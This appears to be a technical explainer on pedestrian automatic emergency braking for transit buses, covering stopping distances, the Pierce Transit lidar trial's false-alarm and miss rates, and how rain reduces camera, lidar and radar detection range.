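# Pedestrian detection and automatic braking on transit vehicles in heavy rain, floods and crowded streets

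## How a transit vehicle detects a person and stops

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not acted. Pedestrian AEB must detect people on foot or on bicycles and predict whether their paths will cross the vehicle's. AEB reached cars before transit vehicles, meaning buses, shuttles and similar vehicles that carry the public on a service and often have standing passengers. *Transit Bus Automation Project* (Nasser, Brewer and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field for the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), found that AEB was on sale in cars and trucks but had not yet reached US transit buses. On 2 December 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-testing body, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* that carmakers had met a voluntary pledge to put AEB on nearly all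 vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

Some transit vehicles now run with no driver. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) uses the scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2, the vehicle gives sustained help with part of the driving while a person supervises. From Level 3 up, the vehicle has an ADS. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervenes for a few seconds at most, so a driver whose vehicle has AEB is still driving.

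That difference affects how each one brakes. Typical AEB waits until the last second because engineers do not yet trust it to overrule a driver who may have seen something the sensors missed (Knight, Dodd and colleagues, 2022, *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard*). An ADS has no driver, so it must handle routine early, gentle braking as well as emergency stops, and if it misses a person, no driver can brake instead. Becker and colleagues found that buses and cars need broadly the same rigour in braking design, but only because a trained operator offset the bus's greater exposure to pedestrians. They warned that this offset may not hold at Levels 4 and 5.

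### From sensor to decision

AEB and ADS use the same sensors. Software can tell a person from a post in a camera image, but it has to infer distance. Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a cloud of points that shows position and shape. Nasser and colleagues rated the camera good at classifying objects, tolerable in rain and poor in fog or snow, and advised against relying on it for closing speed. They rated radar good at measuring range, serviceable in rain, snow and fog, and poor at classifying objects. Most AEB systems at the time used only a front camera, and adding radar lets one sensor confirm what the other detects.

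The system must then recognize the person. Detection range is the distance at which a sensor and its software reliably report an object, and it depends on the object as well as the sensor. Nasser and colleagues listed small pedestrians, and people with strollers, shopping carts or walkers, among the weak points of automatic emergency braking (AEB) on cars. Sensors on a bus sit in a different place and view people from a different angle, so software trained on data from cars may need retraining.

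The system then predicts whether the vehicle will hit a pedestrian. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) describes a simple method for this. For each pedestrian, the software projects a range of possible future positions and takes the fraction that overlap the vehicle's future path as the collision probability. If this probability passes a threshold, the software calculates the risk, which is the time the vehicle needs to brake divided by the time left before impact, capped at 1. If the risk passes a second threshold, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

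Production systems usually build up to full braking in stages. In the sequence that Nasser and colleagues describe, the system first warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, it pressurises the brake lines so that the brakes will act sooner, then gives a short jerk of braking, then cuts engine power and applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too weakly, the system adds force. Most systems do nothing below a minimum speed, for example 5 km/h.

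Each step adds a delay, which the 2019 paper assumed to be 0.2 s for tracking the pedestrian and 0.2 s for the brakes. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites modelling by Haus and colleagues in which cars with shorter delays avoided a larger share of pedestrian collisions, whether they braked late and hard or early and gently.

### Brakes, tyres and the stopping formula

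Most full-size buses use air brakes. A compressor fills storage tanks, and the brake pedal, or an electronic command on buses equipped for it, sends compressed air to a chamber at each wheel, which applies the brake. Air takes time to flow and build pressure, so these brakes respond more slowly than a car's hydraulic brakes, which use a fluid that barely compresses. Nasser and colleagues rated automatic emergency braking red, their worst grade, for ease of transfer to buses, chiefly because bus air brakes had so little electronic control.

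The grip between tyres and road limits how quickly a vehicle can slow down, however hard it brakes. Engineers express deceleration as a fraction of gravity, g. *VLM-VPI* (2026), a simulation study of automated cars, describes 0.2 g as barely noticeable to passengers, 0.4 g as assertive, and 0.7 g as close to the limit on a good dry road.

The distance from the moment of danger to standstill is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

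where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. The first term is distance covered at full speed. The second is the braking itself, and it grows with the square of speed. Take a bus on a dry road at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) with a delay of 0.5 s. It covers 5.6 m before it slows at all. At 0.3 g, or 2.9 metres per second squared, which is about what bus drivers in the Washington State trial described in the next section used in practice, braking takes another 21 m, for a total of about 27 m. At 0.6 g the total is about 16 m.

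| Speed | Distance covered in the 0.5 s delay | Total at 0.3 g | Total at 0.6 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 3.4 m | 11 m | 7 m |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 27 m | 16 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 7.8 m | 49 m | 29 m |

Air brakes build up force gradually, whereas the formula treats them as off and then fully on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the US safety rules for new vehicles, accounted for this buildup in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013), a rule on truck tractors. Its equation is d = ½·v·r + v²/(2a) − a·r²/24, where r is the time the air pressure takes to rise. The last term is a few centimetres, so a steady buildup adds about as much distance as a delay half as long. NHTSA set r at 0.45 s, the brake-timing requirement in its air-brake standard. That standard applies to buses as well as trucks, according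 to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 121; Air brake systems* (2012). At 25 mph the buildup adds about 2.5 m to the stopping distance.

The 0.5 s allowance is also tight. On a prototype bus in Britain, Knight and colleagues put the time for the AEB signal to reach the brakes at about 0.15 s, with another 0.05 s before the bus began to slow. Adding half of NHTSA's ramp time leaves less than 0.1 s for sensing and deciding. Each additional 0.1 s adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance at 25 mph. The equation is less accurate at city speeds because stops from below 35 mph end before the vehicle can reach and hold its steady deceleration, as NHTSA found. NHTSA's test tractor needed 31.2 feet to stop from 20 mph, where the equation gave 30, and the agency dropped its stopping requirements at 20 and 25 mph.

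Whether 16 m or 27 m is short enough depends on how much warning the pedestrian gives. Knight and colleagues cite a review of 48 police files on fatal London bus collisions. In around 87% of cases the person became a recognisable danger less than 2 s before impact, and in around 67% less than 1 s. A driver who takes 0.75 to 1.5 s to react has little chance of stopping in time. At 25 mph, a bus travels 22 m in 2 s. A bus braking at 0.6 g stops within that distance, but one braking at 0.3 g hits the person at about 12 mph. With only 1 s of warning neither stops in time, and the impact speeds are about 17 mph at 0.6 g and 21 mph at 0.3 g. Hard braking may still help, because a flat-fronted bus that is braking sharply at impact is less likely to run over the person it has knocked down.

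### How a bus differs from a car

A bus cannot simply brake like a car, mainly because its passengers do not usually wear seat belts and many are on their feet, paying, changing seats or moving to the door. For corridors that carry standing passengers, the Texas Department of Transportation's *Acceleration and Deceleration* has road designers limit deceleration to 8 feet per second squared (about 0.25 g), compared with the 11.2 (about 0.35 g) they normally assume for cars. Knight and colleagues recorded 3,032 braking events by experienced bus drivers during a week of London driving without passengers, and none exceeded 3.5 metres per second squared (0.36 g). In their track tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) with a crossing pedestrian, the bus's deceleration peaked at 7 to 9 metres per second squared, two to two and a half times as high. Whether passengers fall also depends on how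 quickly the deceleration builds up, which engineers call jerk.

Transit agencies told Becker and colleagues that bus operators check the interior mirror and brake more gently if people are standing, though there is no universal policy. An automatic system that brakes hard for any length of time may therefore need sensors inside the bus as well as outside. Transport for London acknowledges that a minority of passengers already suffer injuries, mostly minor, when drivers brake manually.

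In the stopping formula, mass affects the distance through the deceleration, a, because the brakes must supply a force equal to mass times deceleration. A bus's mass changes over the day as passengers get on and off. Becker and colleagues note that buses need longer stopping distances than cars and so may have to detect people earlier.

Cars mostly avoid dense groups of pedestrians, but a bus drives straight at one whenever it pulls into a stop. People run to catch it, chase it as it leaves, or step off and cross in front of it. Buildings, parked vehicles and the crowd itself block the view. Becker and colleagues were told that at one university, cyclists who may use the campus pavement ride off it into the road at the campus edge. Drivers on the route learn to expect this. The bus itself also hides people close to its front corners and sides from the driver, and a single forward camera does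 not cover the sides either. Around 60% of the fatal collisions in the London files involved the outer fifth of the bus's front on either side.

### Where rain, standing water and crowds come in

Rain impairs both detection and braking. Drops and spray scatter light on its way to the sensor, and water on a lens blurs the picture. Track tests have measured the resulting loss of detection range. Wet tyres also have less grip. If the surface can supply only 0.4 g, a 0.3 g stop from 25 mph still takes 27 m, but a 0.6 g stop lengthens from 16 m to about 22 m. A road that dries unevenly can also leave the wheels on one side with more grip than those on the other. Standing water hides lane markings, kerbs and the depth of the road beneath, and at speed a layer of it can lift the tyres off the surface. AEB is designed to detect objects the vehicle might hit, not floodwater. Nasser and colleagues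 rated driving into a flooded road as highly relevant to transit buses, but their list of conditions that would degrade AEB includes heavy rain and not flooded roads. In crowds, people hide one another, and the software may merge or lose individuals. It also has to predict dozens of paths when only one of them leads into the road.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a warning or braking event when there was no real danger. A false negative is a real danger that the system did not report. Reducing one tends to increase the other because it is unclear until very late whether someone walking briskly towards the kerb will stop there. Software that brakes as the person approaches the kerb will brake for nearly everyone who steps out, but also for many who would have stopped. Software that waits until the person is in the lane produces few false positives, but the bus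 may then have a second left to brake. Knight and colleagues report that early pedestrian systems on cars mostly waited, and so did worst when the outer edge of the vehicle struck the person. In the 2019 algorithm, engineers make this trade-off when they set the two thresholds.

Some early automatic emergency braking systems braked for bridges, because a bridge beyond a slope can look like a vehicle in the road. Another system's radar classified a large truck crossing the road ahead as a possible bridge and ignored it.

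Real emergencies are rare, which makes the balance harder. Suppose a bus passes 1,000 people near the kerb each day and its software wrongly brakes for one in 100,000. Each bus would make one needless emergency stop every 100 days, and a fleet of 200 buses would make two a day, some with people standing. Trucks already have this problem. The trade outlet Land Line reported in November 2026 that a federal investigation into false braking on certain Freightliner trucks, opened after 18 complaints, was still active. In some instances the truck had come to a complete stop in its lane. Air brakes build pressure slowly, so a false alarm that clears within about 0.15 s may not slow a bus much, according to Knight and colleagues.

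Engineers can reduce both missed people and needless stops only by giving the system better evidence, for instance with a second sensor or better prediction of where people will walk. Rain degrades the sensor data, so thresholds that suited a dry day produce more missed people, more needless stops, or both. Retuning the thresholds can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

### Operating limits

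Because a system cannot handle all conditions, developers declare an operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is meant to work. A vehicle with an ADS may run only within these limits. Nasser and colleagues expected that AEB, by contrast, might stay on in all weather, working less well in some, while the driver kept driving.

With braking at 0.3 g and a 0.5 s delay, a vehicle that can detect a person 27 m away can stop within that distance from 25 mph. If rain halves the detection range, the vehicle has to slow to about 17 mph to stop in time. These speeds allow it to stop for a person already standing in the road, but not for one who steps out at a shorter distance. Slowing down for rain also requires something on the vehicle, or someone in a control room, to detect that the range has halved.

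A fixed route makes it harder to choose limits. Becker and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, gives no guidance on conditions that are rare for vehicles in general but routine for one bus. Their example is a railway crossing on the route. An underpass that floods in every storm would be another, because a car might meet it once in years while the bus drives through it many times a day.

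## A lidar braking trial on 30 buses in Washington State

In January 2017 the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) awarded $1.66 million to Pierce Transit, the bus agency for the Tacoma area of Washington State, to test collision warnings and AEB. The agency fitted a lidar-based system to 30 of its 176 buses, but the system never braked a bus in passenger service. It ran silently and logged each time it would have warned the driver. The FTA's *Pierce Transit Automated Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Safety Research and Demonstration Project* (2022), the project's final report, therefore has detailed figures on false alarms and missed hazards but none on automatic stops in traffic. The project team said it had been unable to evaluate the technology conclusively.

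Pierce Transit had already taken part in a trial, begun in 2016, in which eight Washington agencies ran a warning system on 38 buses. The Washington State Transit Insurance Pool, the public body that insures these agencies, estimated from the results that warnings could cut collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 43%, and thought automatic braking might do better. Pierce Transit planned to connect an existing warning system to a separate braking unit, but it could not agree on a contract with the warning system's supplier. DCS Technologies, the Indiana company that made the braking unit, therefore had to supply the sensors as well, and those sensors had not yet been used on a bus.

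### Three lidars under the bike rack

DCS called its product the Pedestrian Avoidance Safety System (PASS). It had three lidars on the front of the bus, and its software tracked up to 32 objects as far as 50 m ahead and 10 m to either side of the bus's path. The lidars took 12 readings a second and measured distance to within about 5 cm. Together they covered 144 degrees horizontally but only 3 degrees vertically, so the scanned area was about half a metre high at a distance of 10 m.

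DCS bolted the lidar sensors beneath the bus's folding bicycle rack. Mounting them inside was ruled out because windscreen glass weakens the lidar signal, and the rack already occupied the best spot, just below the windscreen. From beneath the rack, the sensors covered the road ahead but not the blind spots along the sides of the bus.

PASS could not tell a pedestrian from a car or a traffic cone. Highly reflective objects, such as road signs and reflective tape, saturated the sensors and registered as larger than they were. The project team noted that a camera system would have ignored many of these objects because they are not shaped like people.

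PASS checked whether each object was in the bus's path, allowing for turns, and whether it was closer than a "critical distance". DCS kept the formula for that distance private, but it depended on distance, speed and acceleration. If both were true, PASS was designed to light red lamps in front of the driver, sound a buzzer, cut the throttle and then apply the brakes. It took about 0.02 s to send each command, not counting any delay in the brakes. DCS capped the braking at 0.3 g to protect passengers, and the driver could override it.

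DCS expected the driver to take over from PASS and finish an emergency stop, so the gentle braking served mainly to give the driver more time. Because the driver might not have noticed the hazard, PASS had to act early enough to allow for a full human reaction time. As a result, it also reacted to many hazards that an attentive driver was already handling.

### The track tests and the missing rain results

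DCS and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested PASS on a closed track in Blacksburg, Virginia, in the spring of 2019. They built a copy of a junction on a Pierce Transit route, with a bus shelter, a parked car that could hide a pedestrian, and a motorised belt that pulled a manikin over the crossing at walking or running speed. They made roughly 550 runs of about 150 scenarios, by day and by night. The engineers adapted the scenarios from European new-car tests and an SAE procedure for trucks and buses because they found no comparable US protocol.

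The team tested in simulated rain and fog on 30 April and 7 May, but the Federal Transit Administration published no result specific to rain. The final report gives no rainfall rate for those two days, no count of wet runs and no distance at which PASS detected the manikin through the spray. The separate track report it cites is dated 18 March 2019, six weeks before the first wet test. The only remaining evidence is a specification table in which DCS entered "Yes" beside rain, fog and snow, and a general verdict that performance was satisfactory for the next phase. That verdict rested partly on an informal survey in which the test staff, including DCS's own, rated PASS "acceptable". The list of track conditions does not include snow, which later set off a warning in service.

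On the track, PASS repeatedly mistook the raised reflective tape marking the lanes for an obstacle. DCS moved the sensors and changed the software, which reduced these false alarms, but concluded that it needed to do more before the buses went into service.

### Braking that began too late

When the track tests began, DCS had set PASS to start braking on the assumption that the bus would slow at 0.2 g. The test bus slowed at only 0.11 g, about a third of the 0.3 g cap, so PASS braked too late and the drivers had to make panic stops. The final report gives no reason for the weak braking.

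The stopping formula from the previous section shows the size of the error. At 25 mph, a bus braking at 0.11 g takes 58 m to stop, or about 63 m including the 0.5 s delay. At 0.2 g, the total would be 37 m. If PASS triggered the brakes 37 m from a pedestrian, the bus would still be moving at about 17 mph when it reached them.

| Speed when PASS acts | Stopping distance at the assumed 0.2 g | Stopping distance at the measured 0.11 g | Speed left where a 0.2 g stop would have ended |
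|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 15 m | 24 m | 10 mph |
| 25 mph | 37 m | 63 m | 17 mph |
| 35 mph | 70 m | 121 m | 23 mph |

DCS corrected the calibration by changing the assumed figure to match the measured one, so that PASS braked earlier rather than harder. Stops improved in later runs. But PASS monitored only the first 50 m of road, and a bus at 25 mph needed 63 m to stop. Even if PASS detected a stationary person at 50 m and braked at once, the bus would hit that person at about 12 mph unless the driver also braked. At 0.11 g, PASS could stop the bus within 50 m without the driver's help only from about 22 mph or less. In service, buses were travelling at an average of 22.6 mph when PASS gave a warning.

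Any loss of range in rain would add to this. If rain cut detection to 25 m, PASS would slow the bus only from 25 mph to about 20 mph before impact. If a person steps out late, leaving 2 s of warning, braking at 0.11 g slows a 25 mph bus by about 4 mph.

Early triggering also causes more false alarms. At 25 mph, any stationary object in the bus's path within 50 m is too close for a 0.11 g stop. If DCS kept that setting on the whole fleet, PASS had to react to objects that most drivers would consider comfortably far away.

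### Why the brakes and warnings stayed off

Pierce Transit's maintenance and safety staff took no part in the track tests. They joined the review in autumn 2019, when the test bus returned to Washington, and set up a series of go/no-go decisions. The agency would equip four buses, then 26 more in silent mode, and then decide whether to connect the brakes. Before deciding, managers wanted to know whether PASS met agreed limits on false alarms and misses, whether its braking was safe for passengers, and whether it interfered with other bus systems.

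They also asked the authorities which rules applied. The FTA did not require further testing of buses that the agency already owned. An official at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck and bus companies, replied that no federal vehicle safety standard or government test procedure covered the technology. The Washington State Patrol had no rule either. Pierce Transit was free to switch on the automatic braking without meeting any regulator's performance standard for it.

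In February 2020 the project team, after consulting the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), postponed automatic braking in passenger service. According to the FTA's *Transit Automation Case Study* (2020), Pierce Transit was concerned about safety and liability and did not want to proceed without the support of the bus manufacturer, New Flyer. New Flyer never confirmed that the retrofit was safe. It had moved its engineers to bus ventilation work because of the pandemic, and it pointed out that the buses were 2008 models whose technology it had since replaced.

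In February 2020 the team still planned to give drivers the warnings. It later dropped the warnings too, partly because the agency would have had to train every driver to use equipment installed on only 30 buses. *FTA-Managed Transit Bus Automation Demonstration Projects*, the Federal Transit Administration's table of its grants, confirms that the braking was never activated in passenger service.

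The decision was not a judgement on how accurately PASS detected people, because the accuracy study came more than a year later. But it ruled out the team's planned comparison of equipped buses with others, or of the same buses before and after activation, which could have shown whether PASS prevented collisions. With the lamps and buzzer off, the trial also could not show whether drivers would have trusted the warnings, ignored them or braked sooner.

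### One warning every 22 miles

From 5 November 2020 to 31 July 2021, the 30 buses covered 930,091 miles and logged 42,343 warnings, about one every 22 miles or 1.2 per hour of operation. The most warnings on a single bus in one day was 75. In about a third of cases, the driver was already braking when PASS triggered.

To find out how many warnings were justified, the University of Washington put a second system on four of the buses. Its software analysed video from each bus's existing forward camera. It drew a box around each person or vehicle and estimated the time to collision from how quickly the box grew. When PASS triggered, the second system saved the video from before and after. When it detected a likely collision and PASS did not trigger, it saved the clip as a possible miss. It also saved clips at random.

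From May to July 2021, PASS issued 2,481 warnings on these four buses, and the researchers classified 2,320 of them, or 93.5%, as false. The share was above 90% on every bus. If that rate held for the whole fleet, a driver on an eight-hour shift would have received about ten warnings, nine of them false.

The researchers counted a warning as true only if the object was in the bus's path, the bus braked or swerved hard during the event, and gentler braking would not have avoided the collision. Nearly 60% of the false warnings were counted as false because there was no hard manoeuvre. In one such case, a bus came up behind a red pick-up truck and slowed at no more than 0.185 g. This driver needed no help, but a warning there might have helped a distracted driver. Nearly 40% were counted as false because the object was not in the bus's path. These are harder to defend, and they make up a little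 over a third of all warnings.

The strict definition is closer to the right one for automatic braking. A buzzer that sounds while the driver is already slowing is annoying, but a bus that brakes itself when the driver did not need to brake hard can unsettle standing passengers for no benefit. Another US transit agency had earlier abandoned a pilot of automatic braking because of false alarms, engine throttle faults, and jerky stops that led to slips and falls.

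### Why 93.5% is not a false positive rate

The 93.5% figure is the share of warnings that were false, not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people and vehicles that set off a warning. The researchers defined the rate this way but could not calculate it, because they did not know how many the buses passed. If the four buses had passed a million harmless objects in three months, the 2,320 false warnings would give a false positive rate of about 0.23%.

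Because real emergencies are so rare, a somewhat better sensor would not necessarily reduce the share of false warnings much. For an agency deciding whether to connect the brakes, the number of needless interventions per hour of driving is more useful than either percentage, because it shows how often passengers and drivers would experience one.

The published 2.6% rate of missed hazards is the 441 events in which PASS should have warned and did not, divided by all 17,185 events the researchers checked. Those 17,185 included randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving. Over the full year of recording, such clips made up about 32,000 of some 44,000 events. Adding more of them would lower the percentage without making PASS any better.

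The researchers define the false negative rate as misses divided by dangerous events only. PASS gave 161 warnings that met the test for a real danger and missed 441 events, so by that definition it missed about 73% (441 of 602). This estimate is rough because the written criteria for a miss were looser than those for a true warning, but the real miss rate among dangerous events was probably far higher than 2.6%.

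Vehicles account for 425 of the 441 misses and pedestrians for 16. That does not mean PASS was good at detecting pedestrians. The final report does not break the justified warnings down into people and vehicles, so there is no total to set the 16 against. Three of the misses show different ways to fail:

- On 31 May 2021 a pedestrian was crossing the road about 2 s from a collision, and the bus braked at over 0.3 g. PASS had tracked this person but issued no warning, so the fault lay in the decision and not in the detection.
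- On 28 July a bus braked hard for an SUV at a junction. PASS had picked up the SUV only in scattered readings and never tracked it properly.
- On 1 May a bus pulling in to a stop was briefly on course to mount the kerb where a person was waiting. The rules counted this as a miss, although pulling in to any stop can look much the same.

The bus stop case matters most for crowded streets, because a system that warned at every stop would be useless on a bus route, but it must still warn a driver who is mounting the kerb. None of the misses or warnings in the study coincided with a collision. Other vehicles struck two of the 30 buses during the trial, both in circumstances PASS was not designed to handle.

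### Limits of the accuracy study

The project team warned against treating the camera system as "ground truth", an independent record of what really happened. The camera software could miss things too. If the camera software and PASS both missed a pedestrian, only a randomly chosen clip could reveal the mistake. Rain could make these shared misses more likely, since it degrades both sensors at once. A wet-weather study would need a check that still works in those conditions.

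Hills are another source of error. The researchers used 0.3 g as the threshold for hard braking but had no data on road slope. A bus braking at 0.2 g down a 10% slope would register about 0.3 g on its accelerometer, because gravity adds to the reading. Streets in the Tacoma area are steep enough that DCS had to readjust PASS after moving it from the fairly level track in Virginia.

A bigger limitation for this subject is that the accuracy study ran from May to July, while western Washington gets most of its rain between October and April. Some of the nine months of fleet logs come from the wet season, but they did not record rain or whether the wipers were on. They did record the time and position of each warning, so researchers could match them to weather records to see whether the warning rate rose in rain, but the final report does not include this comparison. The university's cameras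 had also been running since August 2020, but faults interrupted data from three of the four buses between February and April.

Water also got into the equipment on two of the 30 buses in April 2021, when the seals on their sensor housings failed. DCS blamed manufacturing defects. It had tested the design to a standard that covers temporary immersion, but passing that test did not guarantee that every unit built would stay dry through a winter. Both buses were among the four in the accuracy study, which began in May. Few buses had this fault, but a seal that leaks in heavy rain may disable a sensor when the driver's view is worst.

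A different failure occurred on 13 February 2021, when a bus was turning left from a standstill and PASS reported an object less than half a metre from its front. The video showed nothing there. The reported object stayed close to the bus throughout, and the researchers suspected snow on the bicycle rack. They found no such pattern on days without snow. If PASS had been connected to the brakes, the bus could have braked in the middle of the junction.

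### Passengers in gentle stops

A separate Virginia Tech study examined how braking moved passengers. Stereo cameras on two of the buses measured how far passengers' heads moved in the seconds around a PASS warning. The researchers produced 649 motion profiles: 584 of ordinary seated passengers, 40 of people in wheelchairs, 16 of seated people holding something such as a stroller or walker, and nine of people standing.

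The researchers sorted the events by braking strength into bands of up to 0.1 g, 0.1 to 0.2 g and 0.2 to 0.3 g. In every band, seated passengers' heads moved about 8 cm on average in the first 2 s of braking, and no measure differed significantly between bands. Wheelchair users moved about as much as other seated passengers, which the researchers took as a sign that the method needed work, since a secured wheelchair should move less.

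The study therefore suggests that seated passengers cope similarly with any manual braking up to 0.3 g. It cannot show what happens in an emergency stop, because every stop in the sample was manual and none was harder than 0.3 g. The London track tests described in the previous section reached peaks two to three times as high. Because the pandemic had reduced ridership, there were only three standing passengers in each band, too few for a statistical test. The researchers also tried to measure jerk, but the data were too noisy to use.

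Two choices in the method made hard stops and falls even less likely to appear in the data. The system recorded passenger movement only around PASS warnings, so the sample left out hard stops for hazards that PASS had missed. The accuracy study found several such stops above 0.3 g. The researchers also excluded any passenger whose head moved more than 1 m, to remove people changing seats. They attributed the excluded cases to deliberate movement or blocked views, but the same rule would have removed someone who fell.

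Based on these results, the project team recommended that automatic braking imitate a bus driver's normal braking unless there is a "critical and verifiable risk" to someone outside. AEB is meant for those cases, but the trial did not establish how hard a bus may brake in them or how certain PASS's detection would have to be beforehand. Nine out of ten PASS warnings were classed as false, so the warnings alone could not have verified a risk.

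### Later federal bus braking projects

The Federal Transit Administration tried again soon afterwards, with a 2022 funding notice for demonstrations of driver assistance in passenger service. The uses it listed included AEB and pedestrian collision avoidance. The systems had to be on the market or nearly so, which avoided one of Pierce Transit's difficulties, developing a sensor system in the middle of a trial.

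METRO Magazine's *FTA Announces Grants for Research to Improve Bus Safety* lists the six projects, worth $11.6 million, that the FTA chose in June 2023. The largest award, more than $4.5 million, went to Virginia Tech to demonstrate automatic braking and pedestrian collision avoidance on buses and collect data. Colorado's transport department received more than $1.2 million to equip three vehicles on rural routes, and its plans also include automatic emergency braking. Connecticut received $2 million for a project that includes collision avoidance, and the University of Alabama received $2 million to test automation on large buses in simulation and on the road. The other two projects concern bus depots.

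None of these projects had published braking results by the start of 2026. The Federal Transit Administration's annual research report for fiscal 2025 (2026) gave results only for the depot project in Austin, Texas, where an automated bus completed 325 test cases, 126 of them with no operator. *CapMetro Ads Yard Automation Research and Deployment* (Skolrud and Keshmiri, 2025) covered the first phase of that work, but depot tests provide little evidence of how a bus would respond to pedestrians on a street.

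The annual report also lists five recipients for the 2023 round, with combined funding of $7.1 million. Virginia Tech is not among them, and the combined funding differs from the original total by about the size of its award. The report's entry on the programme does not explain the change. If the project has ended, the programme has lost its largest braking study. The FTA's undated project table still lists the Colorado, Connecticut and Alabama projects as "In Planning", though some other entries are clearly out of date.

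The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Automation Research* page, which features a policy document from March 2026, highlights reports on automated shuttles, robotaxi rides and a bus lane, but no later trial of automatic braking for pedestrians. The agency has since offered up to $10 million for bus safety and accessibility research. The University of Maryland's *Notice of Funding Opportunity* sets an application deadline of 28 September 2026, so any braking trial funded by that money would have had little time to produce results by the end of the year.

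## What rain does to sensors in track tests

The Washington State team sprayed its bus sensors with water on two days but never published how it affected them. Other researchers have measured the effect, but only with cars or sensors mounted on a car. Their results show how much detection range can shrink in rain. The consequences for a bus depend on how hard it can brake.

### How rain reaches each sensor

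Rain interferes with a camera both in the air and on the glass. Drops falling near the camera leave bright streaks across the picture. Drops farther away look too small to show up individually, but together they scatter light into a pale haze. In *GSRAIN* (2026), a method for adding artificial rain to reconstructed driving scenes, a higher rainfall rate gives denser streaks close by and thicker haze in the distance. The haze lowers the contrast between a person and the street behind, and it thickens with distance, so distant pedestrians tend to disappear first. Experiments reviewed in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) showed that rain also changes an object's edges and brightness, which detection software relies on.

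A drop of water on the lens or windscreen bends the light passing through it and smears or blanks out a patch of the image. It stays until a wiper, an air current or its own weight moves it, so it can hide the same person for several seconds, whereas a falling drop spoils only a single frame. Traffic also throws up spray, often dirty, at about bumper height, where many cars carry their radar.

At night the camera has less light to work with, and a wet road makes this worse. Wet asphalt reflects much of the headlight beam onwards instead of back to the camera, so the road looks darker, and it reflects street lamps and oncoming headlights as long bright smears. Many systems fail in darkness alone. In a night test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran on 23 vehicles, only one avoided the pedestrian dummy in both scenarios at every speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation*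 (2022). Reflective clothing may not help. When the German motoring club ADAC tested six current cars in the dark, their braking systems reacted late or not at all to pedestrians wearing it, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026).

Lidar emits its own light, but each pulse crosses the rain twice. *The Rain Test Domain*, a paper on an outdoor rain testbed, describes how raindrops scatter, absorb and reflect part of the pulse. The echo from a person gets weaker until the sensor can no longer distinguish it from noise. Drops close to the sensor can also return enough light to register as points in empty air. Rahman, Liu and colleagues found such false points in lidar data recorded during snowfall in *ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions*, a Canadian government study of AEB on two cars. A film of water on the sensor's housing also weakens the pulse in both directions.

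Automotive radar works at 76 to 81 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm, which is thousands of times longer than lidar's. Raindrops therefore weaken a radar beam much less than a lidar beam over the few tens of metres that matter in a city. Pedestrians are harder for radar to detect than cars because a human body returns a much fainter echo than a car's metal panels and corners. As the signal weakens, a person becomes undetectable well before a car does.

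Rahman and colleagues reproduce ratings from a survey of sensors in bad weather, on a scale from 0 (negligible effect) to 5 (severe). From light rain (below 4 mm/h) to heavy rain (above 25 mm/h), the rating rises from 0 to 1 for radar, from 2 to 3 for lidar and from 3 to 4 for cameras. A 4 means weather causes errors 30 to 50% of the time. These ratings are qualitative judgements, and track measurements have since found larger effects on radar than its rating of 1 would suggest.

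### Detection range at 21 and 40 mm/h

The most useful measurements come from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce rain along 200 m of road. In *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe (2024) drove a vehicle carrying cameras, lidars and radars towards a car and a dummy pedestrian in rain averaging 21 or 40 mm/h. The runs imitated an approach that should trigger automatic emergency braking. Detection became less likely as the rain got heavier, especially at long distances, which shortened each sensor's effective range.

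| Sensor | Loss of detection range at 40 mm/h |
|---|---|
| Long-range and short-range cameras | At least 60% |
| Lidars | About 40%, varying with the target |
| Radars, detecting the car | About 20% |
| Object camera with its own driver-assistance software, detecting the car | 20% |

Lidar lost about 1% of its range for every 1 mm/h of rain, or about a fifth at 21 mm/h. This trend is based on only two rain rates and a dry baseline, and it cannot continue indefinitely, since it would reduce the range to zero at 100 mm/h, a rate some test facilities can produce. Rain from towers also differs from natural rain at the same nominal rate.

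Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of two lidars in natural weather in which rain had little effect and fog had a severe one. The rain result can be consistent with the Virginia trend, which predicts a loss of only 5% at 5 mm/h, the rain of an ordinary wet day. A loss that small would be easy to miss.

Two figures in the table are optimistic for a bus because they come from tests with a car as the target. Cowan and Stowe found a larger radar loss for the dummy pedestrian, probably because it returns a weaker signal. The object camera detected only the car, so its 20% figure doesn't apply to people. No sensor in the study had a small loss with the pedestrian target.

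### How far away software reliably finds a person

Detection range is not a sharp line. As a car or person gets farther away, the software's confidence starts to jump about from frame to frame, so a system that brakes when confidence passes a fixed threshold may detect someone, lose them and detect them again. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They score each detection by multiplying the software's confidence by how well its box overlaps the object's true position. The perception characteristics distance is the farthest distance x at which

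P(score at x > y) > p

where y is the required score and p the required probability. A low y and p suit emergency braking for pedestrians, because missing someone is worse than a doubtful detection. Higher values suit tasks in which a false detection could upset the steering. Averaging over many combinations of y and p gives a single distance in metres for each detector.

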